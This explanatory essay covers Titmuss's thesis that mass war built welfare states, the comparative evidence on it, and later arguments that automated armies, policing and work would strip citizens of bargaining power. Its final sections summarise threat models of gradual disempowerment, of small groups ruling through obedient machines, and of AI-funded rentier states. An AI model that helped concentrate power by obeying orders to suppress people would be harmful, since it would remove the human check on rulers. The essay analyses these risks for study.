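# Titmuss's thesis that mass war built the welfare state, and what automated war and work would do to it

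## What Titmuss argued about mass war and social policy

The Titmuss thesis, also known as the warfare-to-welfare hypothesis, is the claim that a state extends social provision to the degree that it needs its population's cooperation in war. Social provision here means public income support, health care, education and housing, along with the taxes that pay for them. The thesis concerns wars of mass mobilisation, in which a government draws a large share of the population into the armed forces and war production. Britain in the two world wars is the standard case. Some recent writers on artificial intelligence start from a similar premise, mostly without citing Titmuss, and ask what happens when states need their citizens less.

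Richard Titmuss (1907–73) left school at 14 without qualifications and worked for an insurance company until his spare-time writing on social questions won him the commission for the official history of Britain's social services in the Second World War. The book earned him a chair at the London School of Economics in 1950. According to the *Introduction* (2022) to a modern edition of his essays, he has a good claim to be the most influential British social scientist of the following two decades.

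Titmuss set out the thesis in the official history and in "War and Social Policy", a lecture he gave at King's College London in 1955 and published in *Essays on 'the Welfare State'* three years later. The history has most of the evidence, and the lecture describes the longer-term pattern.

### The official history

Titmuss (1950) chose three topics from a list of twenty or more for *Problems of Social Policy*: evacuation, the hospital services and the care of people whom bombing had made homeless. All three services grew out of a forecast. In 1924 the Air Staff assumed, based on the German raids of 1917–18, that each ton of bombs dropped on a crowded city would cause fifty casualties, a third of them deaths. Its estimates of the tonnage rose year by year. By March 1939 the Air Ministry was telling the Ministry of Health to expect perhaps 700 tons a day for the first fortnight, which at the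 old ratio meant 35,000 people killed or wounded daily. In the whole of the First World War, the Germans had dropped about 300 tons on Britain and caused 4,820 casualties. Health officials had no way to dispute the forecast. They planned to move mothers and children out of the cities and keep hospital beds empty for the wounded, and they thought of this as civil defence.

The evacuation did not go to plan. There was no stampede out of London, and in the first exodus only 45 per cent of the expected numbers left under the official scheme, according to a review of the book in The Spectator (1950). But those who left brought the poverty of the cities into other people's homes, and within months reports on the condition of the evacuated mothers and children stirred the public conscience. Titmuss thought the timing mattered. In his last chapter, *Unfinished Business*, he points out that the inquiries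 into the state of the people after Waterloo and the Boer War began only once victory was won, whereas this time the pressure for reform could build during five years of war.

The emergency medical service, the state scheme for war casualties, relied on hospitals that the Ministry of Health did not run and could not command. Charitable hospitals were paid to reserve beds for casualties but lost money when they put ordinary patients in them. So beds stood empty for casualties who never came while sick civilians waited for admission. An incomplete inquiry in 1942 found more than 43,000 people on waiting lists in England and Wales, and many hospitals did not list medical cases at all. The Ministry received the complaints and "for the first time in its history", as Titmuss puts it, became the chief champion of people who needed a hospital bed. It kept extending the scheme to new groups.

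Officials had assumed that only the poor would need help when their homes were bombed. But bombs fell on all sorts of homes, and after some serious early failures the government offered help to everyone.

The same change ran through the ordinary social services. Before the war, help for the needy still reflected the poor law, the old system of local relief for the destitute, which treated distress as a personal failing. Local authorities gave children cheap school dinners only on proof that they were both "necessitous" and under-nourished. Schools in England and Wales served 130,000 dinners a day in July 1940 and 1,650,000 by February 1945. The share of children receiving them rose from one in thirty to one in three, and most parents paid a few pence per dinner. Milk policy also changed quickly. A Ministry of Health scheme for cheap milk had failed in 1939, and nobody expected the Treasury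 to subsidise a better one. On 7 June 1940, five days after the evacuation of the army from Dunkirk, a committee of the War Cabinet approved a subsidised daily pint, at less than half the usual price, for every child under five and every expectant or nursing mother, with free milk for the poorest.

Old people were much poorer than anyone in government had supposed. Officials believed that about 275,000 pensioners were drawing extra relief from the poor law. Parliament offered supplements outside the poor law in 1940, and more than a million pensioners eventually received them.

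*Unfinished Business* also contains a widely quoted sentence about the summer of 1940. Titmuss writes that the people's mood and values changed when the army had been beaten in France and an invasion was likely: "If dangers were to be shared, then resources should also be shared." He called this a broad generalisation and expected later historians to revise it. Some have since disputed how deep the wartime solidarity went.

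### Four stages of official concern

In his lecture *War and social policy*, Titmuss looks back beyond 1940, as far as the Greeks during the Persian invasion of 480 BC. He describes four stages in modern Britain, and at each one the state at war has reason to care about more people, or about more of their lives.

In the early and middle nineteenth century, armies were growing and the worry was whether the country had enough men. Then the techniques of war began to require more of each soldier, physically and mentally, and attention moved to the quality of recruits. Titmuss (1939) had himself written on this subject months before the war, reporting in *Man-Power and Health* that the Regular Army turned away 42,000 volunteers in one year and that some of the same young men would now face conscription.

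The third stage began with the Boer War of 1899–1902, which Britain fought in South Africa. Recruiting officers found many volunteers too small or too sick to serve, though the share they rejected is uncertain. The historian John Burnett, in *First World War*, puts it at 38 per cent, even after the army had cut its minimum height to five feet. A major general cited by the historian Jessica Meyer, in *Welfare and Warfare*, claimed 60 per cent. The army could not repair in adult recruits the damage done in early childhood, so the fitness of soldiers became a question about the health of children, and hence of the whole population. The government set up an Inter-Departmental Committee on Physical Deterioration, which in 1904 recommended health visitors and sterilised milk.

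Burnett notes that the social investigators Charles Booth and Seebohm Rowntree had already published surveys of urban poverty, with little direct effect on government. The recruiting figures showed much the same poverty, but they led the government to appoint a committee. This gives Titmuss considerable support, although the committee's proposals were modest. As Meyer points out, they did not address low wages or bad housing.

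In the fourth stage, civilians take part in the war themselves. Britain partly reached this stage in the First World War, when it paid separation allowances to the families of serving men, partly to get men to enlist and partly to keep up morale at home. By 1918, on Meyer's figures, the allowances supported 1.5 million wives and 7 million children at more than £100 million a year. But a family qualified only through its soldier. In the Second World War, munitions workers and bombed households were taking part on their own account, and their health and willingness to carry on became military concerns. According to the lecture, as Meyer quotes it, a war that took "virtually the effort of all citizens" led to demands for provision "irrespective of class, creed or military category".

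### Andreski and the share of people under arms

A year before the lecture, the sociologist Stanislav Andreski had published a far more general theory in *Military Organization and Society* (1954), which ranges from ancient Greece and China to medieval Poland. He argued that economic power derives from "the ability to compel through the use or the threat of violence". Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a blog essay on the book, quotes him as saying that those who wield military power almost always form the top layer of society. A society's level of inequality should then depend on how many of its members have a share in that power.

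Andreski measures this by the military participation ratio, the share of a population that a society uses for military purposes. A country of ten million people has a ratio of 2 per cent with 200,000 in its forces and 10 per cent with a million. Other things being equal, a society with a higher ratio is less stratified.

The cost of weapons helps set the ratio. When a fighter needs a warhorse, armour and training from boyhood, few families can produce one, and those few can take a large part of what everyone else grows. When a cheap weapon and some weeks of drill are enough, a king who arms only his nobles risks losing to a neighbour who arms the peasants. If he arms his own peasants, he then has to rule people who have weapons and know how to use them.

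Andreski also considers what he calls the facility of suppression, or how easily an organised force can put down the rest of the population. Where it is high, rulers can maintain steep inequalities because resistance is hopeless. He was gloomy about his own century, writing of "the increasing preponderance of organized armed forces over the unarmed population". He thought that this, together with better transport, would make it fairly easy to hold down even the whole world. He also argued that large forces encourage hierarchy and state control, so a population with a mass army might gain equality but lose freedom.

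Andreski's theory is close to Titmuss's, but in Andreski's ordinary people gain because they share in the means of violence, while in Titmuss's it is enough that the state needs something from them. A woman filling shells in a factory has no rifle, but if she stays at home, falls ill or works slowly, the guns run short of shells. This gives her bargaining power, meaning what people can obtain from rulers or employers because their cooperation is needed and can be withheld.

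### Solidarity and need

Titmuss combines two explanations, solidarity and need. In the first, people who sit through the same air raids come to want resources shared more fairly, and the government responds. Jefferys (2009), in *British Politics and Social Policy during the Second World War*, sums up the official history in roughly this way, as an argument that total war and Churchill's coalition of 1940 led to a fundamentally new attitude to welfare. In the second, rulers make social provision because they need fit soldiers, workers at their benches and civilians who do not give up, whatever anybody feels about fairness. Titmuss uses both explanations in *Unfinished Business*, where he credits some measures to common humanity and others to the war machine's demand "for more men and more work". He also credits accident and the discovery of hidden hardship.

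The two explanations imply different beneficiaries. Solidarity should extend benefits to everyone who shares the danger, including people who cannot contribute to the war effort, while need should favour those who can.

On this test Titmuss's own evidence is mixed. Hospital beds were allocated by how much the war effort needed the patient. Servicemen had the best of everything, followed by war victims and war workers, with ordinary sick civilians well behind. The aged and the chronically ill came last, in part, Titmuss says, because they were not likely to be "useful citizens" again. Yet in the same years a million pensioners received supplements, and very few of them can have been any use to the army. A defender of the need explanation might reply, quite plausibly, that a soldier fights better when his mother is not living on poor relief. But if such indirect effects on morale count, almost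 any benefit can be called a military measure, and it becomes hard to say what evidence would tell against the explanation.

School meals fit neither explanation neatly. When three ministers asked the War Cabinet for more money in 1941, they cited rising infant deaths and tuberculosis. They also said food was so short that the children of well-off parents might go without too. A means test makes little sense when even parents with money may not be able to buy enough food.

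The need explanation implies that the military case for welfare depends on how much each extra person adds to the war effort. In an invented example, a country at war could spend £100 million a year on clinics and school dinners. Its planners estimate that this would give them 200,000 more fit and willing soldiers and workers, each worth £1,000 a year to the war effort. The return would be £200 million, so even a cabinet with no charitable motive would pay. Then new weapons arrive that need very few people to make or use them, and the value of each extra person falls to £50 a year. The same spending would now return only £10 million, so there would no longer be a military case for it, even though the enemy was as dangerous and the children as hungry as before.

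Titmuss's thesis is that a war produces welfare only to the extent that fighting it depends on the mass of the people. Anyone who accepts this for 1940 also has to accept that the pressure for welfare weakens when that dependence ends. But this removes only one of several reasons to keep the clinics open. The cabinet may still do so because patients vote, or because ministers have come to believe in them.

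Solidarity in that country depends on whether its cities are bombed. If a few specialists do the fighting but the enemy still bombs the cities, the government no longer needs its people, but they still share a danger, and on Titmuss's first explanation they should still want to share resources. By contrast, a country that sends a conscript army to fight far away, and whose own cities are never hit, needs a great many of its people, while most of the rest are safe.

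## Whether mass war built the welfare states

Titmuss took his evidence from Britain, but one country's history is not enough to test his thesis. By the time the National Health Service opened in 1948, Britain had been through total war, but it also had nearly four decades of national insurance behind it and had elected a Labour government with a large majority. To separate such causes, political scientists have compared countries hit hard by the world wars with countries that were less affected. A group around Herbert Obinger at the University of Bremen has done much of this work. Its results support the claim that war enlarged welfare states, but give less support to the claim that it did so because governments needed their people.

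### Before, during and after the fighting

*Mass Warfare and the Welfare State* (Obinger and Petersen, 2017) reviews the research on Western countries and separates what governments did while preparing for war, during it and afterwards.

Unfit recruits worried many governments besides the British. In 1828 a Prussian general complained to his king that child labour in the Rhineland's textile mills was depriving the army of soldiers, and his report led to a law against employing children under nine. In Austria-Hungary, 70 per cent of recruits failed their first physical examination in 1912. In Japan, 40 per cent of young men failed the examination in 1935, and senior officers asked for a ministry of health. By the end of 1938 the country had a welfare ministry and a national health insurance law. These cases fit the need explanation well, because army officers asked for the reforms and gave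 their reasons.

Once a war began, governments also needed people to stay at work. Germany's Auxiliary Service Law of 1916 obliged men aged 17 to 60 to work in the arms industry. In return, the government gave workers' representatives seats on arbitration boards and accepted trade unions as partners for the first time. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, said, "We cannot win the war against the working class". Democracies tended to make promises in return. Britain's most famous promise was the Beveridge Report of 1942, a plan for comprehensive social insurance. The Nazi labour ministry translated it for internal use.

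After each world war, many governments gave the vote to men who had fought and women who had worked in war industries, and the new voters could then press for benefits. Governments also had millions of soldiers coming home. In 1918 Britain began paying an "out-of-work donation" to discharged servicemen and then to unemployed civilians. Ministers intended it as a stopgap, but by 1920 they feared what would happen when it ended, and they brought in unemployment insurance for most workers. Germany had to look after 1.5 million disabled ex-servicemen, half a million war widows and almost two million orphans. *Warfare spurred on the welfare state in the 20th century* (Starke, 2018) puts the cost of veterans at up to a fifth of the young republic's budget.

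Wars also left governments with more money. In a 1961 book on British public spending, the economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman described a "displacement effect", in which taxes and spending that rise in a war tend to stay above their old level afterwards. In wartime people put up with taxes they would have refused before, and they get used to them. When the military budget shrinks, the tax offices and the revenue are still there, and ministers can spend the money on pensions or housing, or on new weapons. Obinger and Petersen think Cold War military spending may be why the United States only partly kept Roosevelt's wartime promises of social rights.

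### How much more the hard-hit countries spent

Obinger and Schmitt (2017), in *The impact of the Second World War on postwar social spending*, scored 18 Western countries on how intensely they had experienced the war, based on how long they were involved, their casualties, their economic gains or losses and whether there was fighting on their own soil. They then estimated how far higher scores went with higher social spending from 1950 to 1980. They allowed for national income, the share of old people, openness to trade, the strength of left-wing parties in government and the age of each country's welfare programmes.

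Each additional unit on the index, roughly the difference between Norway and Italy, was associated with extra social spending of 1.14 percentage points of GDP. Starke points out that average social spending in the early 1950s was only 8.5 per cent of GDP, so a country at that average would have moved to about 9.6 per cent. The effect had disappeared about 25 years after the war, while spending continued to rise for other reasons.

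War also seems to have helped countries pass the most contentious welfare programmes. Obinger and Schmitt (2020) studied unemployment insurance, which met especially strong opposition because it pays people who are able to work. Before 1914 only Britain had a compulsory national scheme, and it was limited. By 1940 almost every Western country had some form of unemployment benefit, though the Great Depression set off some of those reforms.

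Some of the 1.14 points in the spending result may simply be the cost of looking after people whom the war had harmed, because total social spending includes pensions for disabled soldiers, widows and other war victims. In 1950 these payments ranged from zero to over 30 per cent of the total across countries, according to Obinger, Schmitt and Seelkopf (2022), in *Mass Warfare and the Development of the Modern Welfare State*, though they report that civilian programmes grew too. Several of the worst-hit countries, including Germany and Belgium, had also built welfare programmes early and were already spending more before the war. With only 18 countries, statistical controls can only partly account for these earlier differences.

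A bigger difficulty for Titmuss's thesis is that the index does not count how many people a government put into uniform or war work. *War mobilization or war destruction?* (Haffert 2019) gives the resulting ranking of eleven belligerents. Germany comes first, followed by Austria, Japan, Italy, Finland and Britain, and the United States, which mobilised on an enormous scale, is last. A high score mostly means that a country suffered. The study therefore shows that states spent more after a terrible war. Titmuss would have expected this, but so would anyone who thinks that ruined countries have more people in need.

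### The conscription of wealth

Taxes offer a better test, because there the argument depends on who had to serve. New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of a book by the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, describes two familiar arguments about fair taxation, that the state should treat everyone equally and that it should take more from the rich because they will miss the money less. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that mass armies made a third argument persuasive, known as the equal sacrifice argument. If the state takes a poor man's labour, and perhaps his life, while a factory owner stays at home and profits from war orders, the owner should pay more tax to compensate.

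Top rates of income tax rose sharply with the First World War. The top rate in the United States went from 7 to 77 per cent during the war, while Britain's rose from 8.3 to 60 per cent by 1920 and France's from 2 to 50 per cent by 1919. In the Second World War, neutral Sweden raised its top rate from 18.7 to 24 per cent to pay for defence.

But governments at war need money whatever anyone thinks is fair. Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, therefore looked at two centuries of inheritance taxes. They compared how tax rates changed in countries that mobilised mass armies with how they changed over the same period in countries that did not, and made a similar comparison for extensions of the vote. They found very strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised the tax on inherited wealth and little evidence that a wider suffrage did. This counts against the view that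 war helped the poor mainly by giving them the vote, although poor voters might want other things besides an inheritance tax.

Other researchers have found limits to the effect. The rich also lobby in wartime, and they expect the war to cost them property. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, find that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where the rich lacked the economic resources to prevent it. Haffert finds that countries with heavy war damage raised top tax rates much less than other belligerents. Haffert's explanation is that these countries needed to rebuild, so their governments wanted the owners of capital to have money to invest.

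Wartime destruction went with higher social spending in the spending study, but with lower taxes on the rich in Haffert's. The United States, which suffered very little damage at home, had very high top tax rates and a fairly small welfare state. The equal sacrifice argument helps explain who paid for the wars, but it is much weaker at explaining what governments spent the money on afterwards.

### Equality without welfare

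In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that since the Stone Age only four kinds of event have greatly reduced economic inequality: mass-mobilisation war, revolution, the collapse of states and lethal plague. His subject is the distribution of income and wealth, not the provision of welfare, though writers on war and welfare often cite him. In an invented country where the rich own 600 of every 1,000 units of wealth, a war that destroyed half of what they own and nothing else would cut their share from 60 to 43 per cent. The country would become much more equal without any new pensions or medical care.

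Scheidel himself thinks the welfare state did little to reduce inequality. In a review quoted by his publisher, the political scientist James C. Scott says Scheidel shows that its effect was "comparatively trivial", as were those of trade unions and the vote.

Hoyer (2018), in *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account*, thinks this leaves out a step, because the same shock can have different results under different laws. The Black Death made labour scarce across Europe, but workers' gains were larger and lasted longer in the north-west, where restrictions on workers fell away, than in the east, where lords kept or tightened them. Hoyer also points to Portugal, where inequality dropped sharply during the Second World War although it largely escaped the violence. Scheidel concedes that the reasons for this drop "remain to be explained".

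### What Britain already had

Historians have criticised the thesis most sharply as an account of Britain. David Edgerton, whose argument Starke summarises, is among those who think it largely a myth that the welfare state was born in the Blitz. National Insurance had important foundations from before the Second World War, and its expansion in the 1920s owed something to the First. The main addition of the 1940s was the health service. *British Social Policy and the Second World War* puts the decisive change of outlook before 1939, by which time the state's responsibility for the welfare of ordinary citizens was beyond question. It also sets out the view that Britain's rulers had granted insurance and pensions largely from fear that an organised working class might take power through the Labour party or by revolution.

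Some of this criticism disputes only the date, because if the First World War drove the expansion of the 1920s, a mass war was still responsible. Fear of organised workers is a more serious rival explanation, since people who can vote and strike have bargaining power in peacetime too. Defenders of the thesis can reply that the war itself made revolution more likely. *World wars and the establishment of welfare ministries* considers the Bolshevik Revolution and the Spanish flu as alternative explanations for the new ministries of those years, but still concludes that the First World War was the root cause.

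The historian José Harris examined wartime consensus in a chapter of *The Emergence of the Welfare State in Britain and Germany 1850-1950* (1981). Titmuss had written mainly about emergency services, where one would expect a war to make a difference. Harris looked at ordinary social policy and the planning of post-war reconstruction, and asked what the public and officials had really expected. She thought historians would have to understand the consensus better before they could reject or sustain Titmuss's wider thesis.

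There is now some direct evidence that danger changes people's views. During the Second World War, Allied aircraft accidentally bombed several Swiss towns. *War, solidarity and welfare attitudes* (Frizell, Muliavka and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Walter and Emmenegger of the referendums that followed, which found that voters in those towns gave more support to unemployment insurance than voters in places that were not bombed. The Swiss state had no special need of people in the bombed towns, so such a need cannot explain the effect. Solidarity may not explain it either, because people who have seen a house destroyed may just want better insurance.

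Frizell and colleagues also surveyed Ukrainians by telephone in March 2023, a year after the full-scale Russian invasion. People close to the violence were more willing to give money to Ukrainians from other places, and those whose finances had suffered were more supportive of social spending. Neither experience strengthened the wish to share the costs of war fairly by much, and the equal sacrifice argument relies on that attitude. Solidarity also had limits. *Who Deserves Support During Wartime?* reports a late 2024 survey of displaced Ukrainians in which most respondents agreed with restricting their own living allowance to poor and vulnerable people and excluding unemployed people who were able to work.

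### Neutral countries and weak labour movements

Social spending stagnated or fell in many countries during the world wars because the money went to armies, which seems to count against the thesis that war builds welfare states. Defenders of the thesis reply that wartime budgets are the wrong measure, since governments were promising benefits for later. *The Impact of War on Welfare State Development in Germany* reports that war's effects on the big German insurance schemes were mostly indirect and slow. The government brought trade unions into the running of the war economy, which helped prepare the way for unemployment insurance in 1927.

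Sweden and Switzerland present a different problem, because both built up their welfare states without fighting. But neutral countries mobilised too. Switzerland compensated men called up for service and modelled its postwar old-age pension on that scheme. Sweden introduced an allowance for soldiers' families and later turned it into a general family allowance. These examples partly answer the objection, but Obinger and Petersen accept that the war affected the Swiss welfare state much less than those of countries that fought.

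In Japan and South Korea, by contrast, war had a massive impact, but left-wing parties were weak and both countries continued to rely heavily on private provision. Obinger and Petersen conclude that war was necessary for the shift from private to public welfare, though not sufficient. But "necessary" looks too strong for Scandinavia, where the war had far less impact and powerful left-wing parties still drove markets out of social provision. It is easier to defend the review's more modest claim that war was one important cause of welfare states, and not necessarily the most important.

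### Who gets rewarded for service

Some groups within a country have also gained much more from war than others. Levy (2012), in *Rewarding Sacrifice*, attributes this to convertibility, his term for a group's ability to turn the standing it gains from military service into rights and advantages in civilian life. Unlike a soldier's pay, which is worth the same to anyone, his prestige benefits him only as far as civilians are willing to reward it.

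Levy expects convertibility to be high when a large share of the population serves and the threat looks serious. It should also be higher when the political culture treats citizenship as something people earn by doing their duty, when civilian employers value what the army teaches, and when groups form an identity in the army that they can use outside it. In Israel, Ashkenazi Jews, whose families came mainly from Europe, turned their leading position in the army into a leading position in society. Mizrahi Jews, from Muslim countries, gained some status by serving, and gained more because the army excluded Palestinian citizens. In the United States, black veterans of the Second World War used their service to demand rights from a country whose army had helped keep them in an inferior position.

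Levy offers these ideas as hypotheses and does not test them. If he is right, a state can depend heavily on people and still give them little. A woman in a shell factory may be as necessary as a man at the front, but if the public honours only the man, he will find it easier to claim a reward after the war. Service can also lose its value when everyone gets the same benefits without it. Once the US government was giving large sums to ordinary college students, the sociologist Charles Moskos complained that it had created "a G.I. Bill without the G.I.", referring to the 1944 law that paid for veterans' education.

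### Which mechanisms depend on needing people

Obinger and colleagues admit that the mechanisms are hard to separate, because a major war affects everything at once. But we can still ask whether each one would work in a country that could fight without most of its population.

Four of them would lose their force. A government that needs few recruits has little military reason to care whether young men are healthy. If machines make the munitions, it does not have to win the loyalty of munitions workers. Nobody can ask the rich to match the sacrifice of conscripts when there are no conscripts. People who have not served cannot claim the vote in return for service, though they may have other claims to it.

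The remaining mechanisms depend on the damage a war does and the money it costs. Families who are bombed out need housing even if the army doesn't need them. Hyperinflation can wipe out private savings and pension funds, after which people turn to the state. Civilian victims would still need care, although a smaller army would leave fewer disabled veterans. A war fought with expensive machines would still push governments to find new taxes, which might well outlast the war.

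Those taxes need not fall on the rich. The First World War led Germany to introduce both a national income tax and a general sales tax, which shoppers of every class pay. Without conscripts, a finance minister would have the same bills to pay but one fewer argument for taxing the wealthy to pay them.

Automation therefore directly affects only the mechanisms that work through need. Scheve and Stasavage's tax findings involve such a mechanism, since they rest on mass mobilisation. Obinger and Schmitt's spending result is mostly explained by damage and its costs, so a war between machines could produce a similar result if it flattened cities.

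## The argument that automation removes citizens' bargaining power

Several writers on war, economics and AI expect machines to leave states with much less need of their people. They worry that ordinary people would then lose more than their jobs, because they would have little left with which to bargain. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Rulers grant welfare and political rights partly because they need ordinary people as soldiers, workers and taxpayers, and those people can refuse to cooperate.
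2. Machines can take over the fighting and the policing.
3. Machines can also take over the work, and governments can then live on taxes from the companies that own them.
4. Rulers therefore lose much of their reason to grant welfare and rights, and ordinary people lose much of their power to insist on them.

The conclusion is about a government's incentives, and a government might keep paying pensions for decades after it lost its selfish reason to do so.

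### Armies that need fewer people

Starke gives the most cautious version. He argues that mass war built up welfare states in the twentieth century, but doubts that war will do so again. Almost every rich country has replaced its mass army with volunteers. Nuclear weapons, cruise missiles and drones have reduced the need for large forces, and voters have become unwilling to accept heavy losses in distant wars. He allows for exceptions such as Israel, which still conscripts both men and women, with massive effects on its welfare state. Veterans and their families there, and to a lesser extent in the United States, get increasingly generous benefits, which leaves civilians behind.

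Starke predicts only that war will stop adding to the welfare state, not that the welfare state will shrink. Social spending kept growing after the effect of the Second World War had worn off.

The historian Harold James goes further in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate by treating war and work together. He argues that both world wars widened the franchise because soldiers and their families needed a reward for their sacrifices. Machines then took over much of the physical work and some of the mental work, and now that they are taking over the fighting, James writes, "power is moving away from the people again". He also notes that the old worry about unfit recruits has returned. In 2017 the Pentagon estimated that 71 per cent of Americans aged 17 to 24 were unfit to serve, and the share has since risen to 77 per cent. After the Boer War, figures like these led the British government to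 look into children's health, but a government with enough drones can use them to make up for the missing recruits.

States can also reduce their dependence on particular groups without automation. James points out that Vladimir Putin has fought in Ukraine with mercenaries, prisoners and men from Russia's periphery, and has asked much less of people in Moscow and St Petersburg.

An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) applies the military argument to the decision to go to war. Rulers needed the public's support to fight once peasants with muskets replaced knights, it argues, and an army of drones would remove that need. Citizens would lose control over war, which matters to democracy but is a different loss from losing pensions or schools.

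### Soldiers and police who cannot refuse

Rulers may also make concessions because they fear their people. This part of the argument is closer to Andreski than to Titmuss, since Andreski thought equality depended on how many people shared in the means of violence.

The economics writer Noah Smith made this argument in a 2013 Quartz essay, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society like we haven't seen in 700 years*. He argues that noblemen who had trained all their lives ruled the battlefield for centuries, until guns let a farmer with two weeks' training shoot one of them off his horse. Rulers then had to win over large numbers of ordinary men. Smith expects that once robot armies cost less than infantry, the few people who own them will be able to do as they like to everyone else. Many people worry about the day when the richest 1 per cent no longer need the other 99, he writes, but "what's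 really scary is when they don't fear the 99% either". Smith thinks this also defeats the usual answer to mass unemployment, taxing the rich to pay everyone an income, because rich people with their own armies are unlikely to accept it.

Smith's history is open to doubt. One reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online forum post that makes much the same case, replied that longbows, pikes and gunpowder had ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, and asked why democracy had not followed. Smith partly concedes the point in *The future of war is the future of society*, a 2025 follow-up on his blog Noahpinion. He says European states had guns by the 1400s but could not field massive gunpowder armies until the 1600s, partly because they first had to get better at collecting taxes.

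In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracies arose, Von Knebel (2026) finds little correlation between democracy and a heavily armed population. Von Knebel gives more weight to recruitment than to fear of an armed public, since rulers found it easier to raise large armies when they also gave political rights to the men they called up.

But even people without rifles have some hold over their rulers, who need someone to carry out their orders. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe two ways this restrains a government. It cannot do too much harm to the groups from which it recruits its soldiers and police, who might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. If a minister wants troops to fire on strikers, and some of the troops have brothers in the crowd, the minister may never give the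 order for fear that they will disobey. The possibility of refusal can therefore protect the strikers even if nobody refuses.

Robots, unlike soldiers and police, have no relatives among the protesters they might be sent to suppress. John Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, writes that draft-dodging, desertion and mutiny "are solved problems when robots predominate". The political scientists Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk (2016), in *When the Robots Rise*, point out that elites have always found large armies and police forces expensive to maintain and difficult to keep loyal. They accept that a few people would still have to monitor the machines, but argue that in a country with little other work, the rich could pay these people so well that hardly any would change sides.

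Another reader of the forum post doubted that this would be enough, because no practical number of robots could, in this reader's view, protect mines and factories against a truly hostile population unless the rulers were willing to kill or drive out the people living there. A partial answer from Kulveit and colleagues is that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it grew that far.

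The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, warns that military AI could let a small group rule all of humanity by force, without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. He thinks this is a greater long-term danger than weapons that hit the wrong people. But he thinks AI systems designed to act on human values would be unlikely to stage a coup for a ruling elite. If so, machines could still refuse orders, but only if someone designs them to, and a government that wants obedient troops is unlikely to ask for that. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) leaves open whether AI systems in control of dangerous weapons can allow for human disobedience at all.

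### Work, taxes and the comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well largely because they need people to function. Voting and consumer choice also help, but this dependence may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. A government that relies on taxing that labour gains when its people are healthy and skilled. If AI systems come to do most of the work and inventing, more of the government's revenue will come from AI profits, and it will have less to gain from schools and clinics.

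They make a similar point about the law. Human judges and officials use their own judgement when they apply a rule. If AI systems draft and interpret laws, there will be less room for such judgement, and citizens may find the rules too complicated to use in their own defence.

Von Knebel notices a weakness in the claim about schools. Educating the workforce took decades to pay off, and the gains were spread so widely that no single factory owner had much reason to want it. If states built schools only partly to meet employers' needs, they would still have some reason to keep them once work is automated.

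Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare states funded by AI with rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing their people's work. They argue that powerful institutions look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the institutions' hold on power by voting or rebelling. An oil state earns nothing extra by improving its schools, and it invests only what it takes to get the oil to the port. Drago and Laine expect much the same of a state that gets its money from AI capable of nearly all work. Those in power will have no economic incentive to fund schools, they say, even if parents still want human teachers.

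They expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, which gives even Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, and extracting it takes workers. AI will keep improving and may eventually run without workers. Countries also compete, so a government that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income could fall behind one that did not.

*The Intelligence Curse* also suggests looking at where governments get their revenue to tell whether this is happening. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries start to depend on AI companies for revenue as these two do on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse has taken hold.

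The comparison with oil states assumes that governments manage to collect the money. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) starts from the gap between European Union countries' taxes on labour and on capital. It cites a model by Casas and Torres in which, if tax rates stay the same, tax receipts fall relative to output as automation advances, because machines replace workers who bore much of the tax burden. Such a government might cut welfare for lack of money while still depending on the people it taxed. It would resemble an oil state only after moving its taxes onto the owners of the machines.

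Rentier states also vary widely in how they treat their people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, but Drago and Laine quote research by Eibl and Hertog showing that Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 by 2010. Eibl and Hertog find that credible threats of revolt led most Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. Drago and Laine reply that rulers who make concessions under threat can later reverse them, and that AI surveillance and autonomous drones would make revolt much less of a threat.

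This reply shows that the comparison with oil is not enough on its own to support the argument. A ruler with plenty of oil money and a restless population may well spend it on hospitals. Drago and Laine's prediction of neglect holds only if machines take over policing as well as work.

### Losing both roles

Rich countries kept their welfare states after they gave up their mass armies. Elections and habit may explain much of this, but according to the argument from bargaining power, welfare states survived because workers could still strike and still paid most of the taxes.

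In an invented country, the government collects £120 billion a year, £90 billion of it from taxes on people's work. Ministers want to save £5 billion by cutting pensions, and the unions threaten a month-long general strike. The strike would cost £7.5 billion in lost taxes, so the cut is not worth making. After automation, only £12 billion comes from taxes on people's work. The same strike would then cost £1 billion, so ministers could afford to cut pensions and wait for the strike to end.

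The strikers could still block the roads to the data centres. The government would then need police to clear the roads, and human police might refuse. If machines do the policing too, ministers can ignore both the strike and the blockade. People keep some bargaining power as long as they are needed as either workers or police. Drutman and Mounk describe a country that needs them as neither, where even a general strike would hardly matter to the rich and the economy could carry on amid "an intensely hostile population".

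Generous benefits would not restore citizens' bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if a government taxes AI profits and hands out the money, people depend on the state for their living while the state depends much less on them. A pensioner in such a country might live better than before but have less power to object if the payments stopped.

### Who draws on whom

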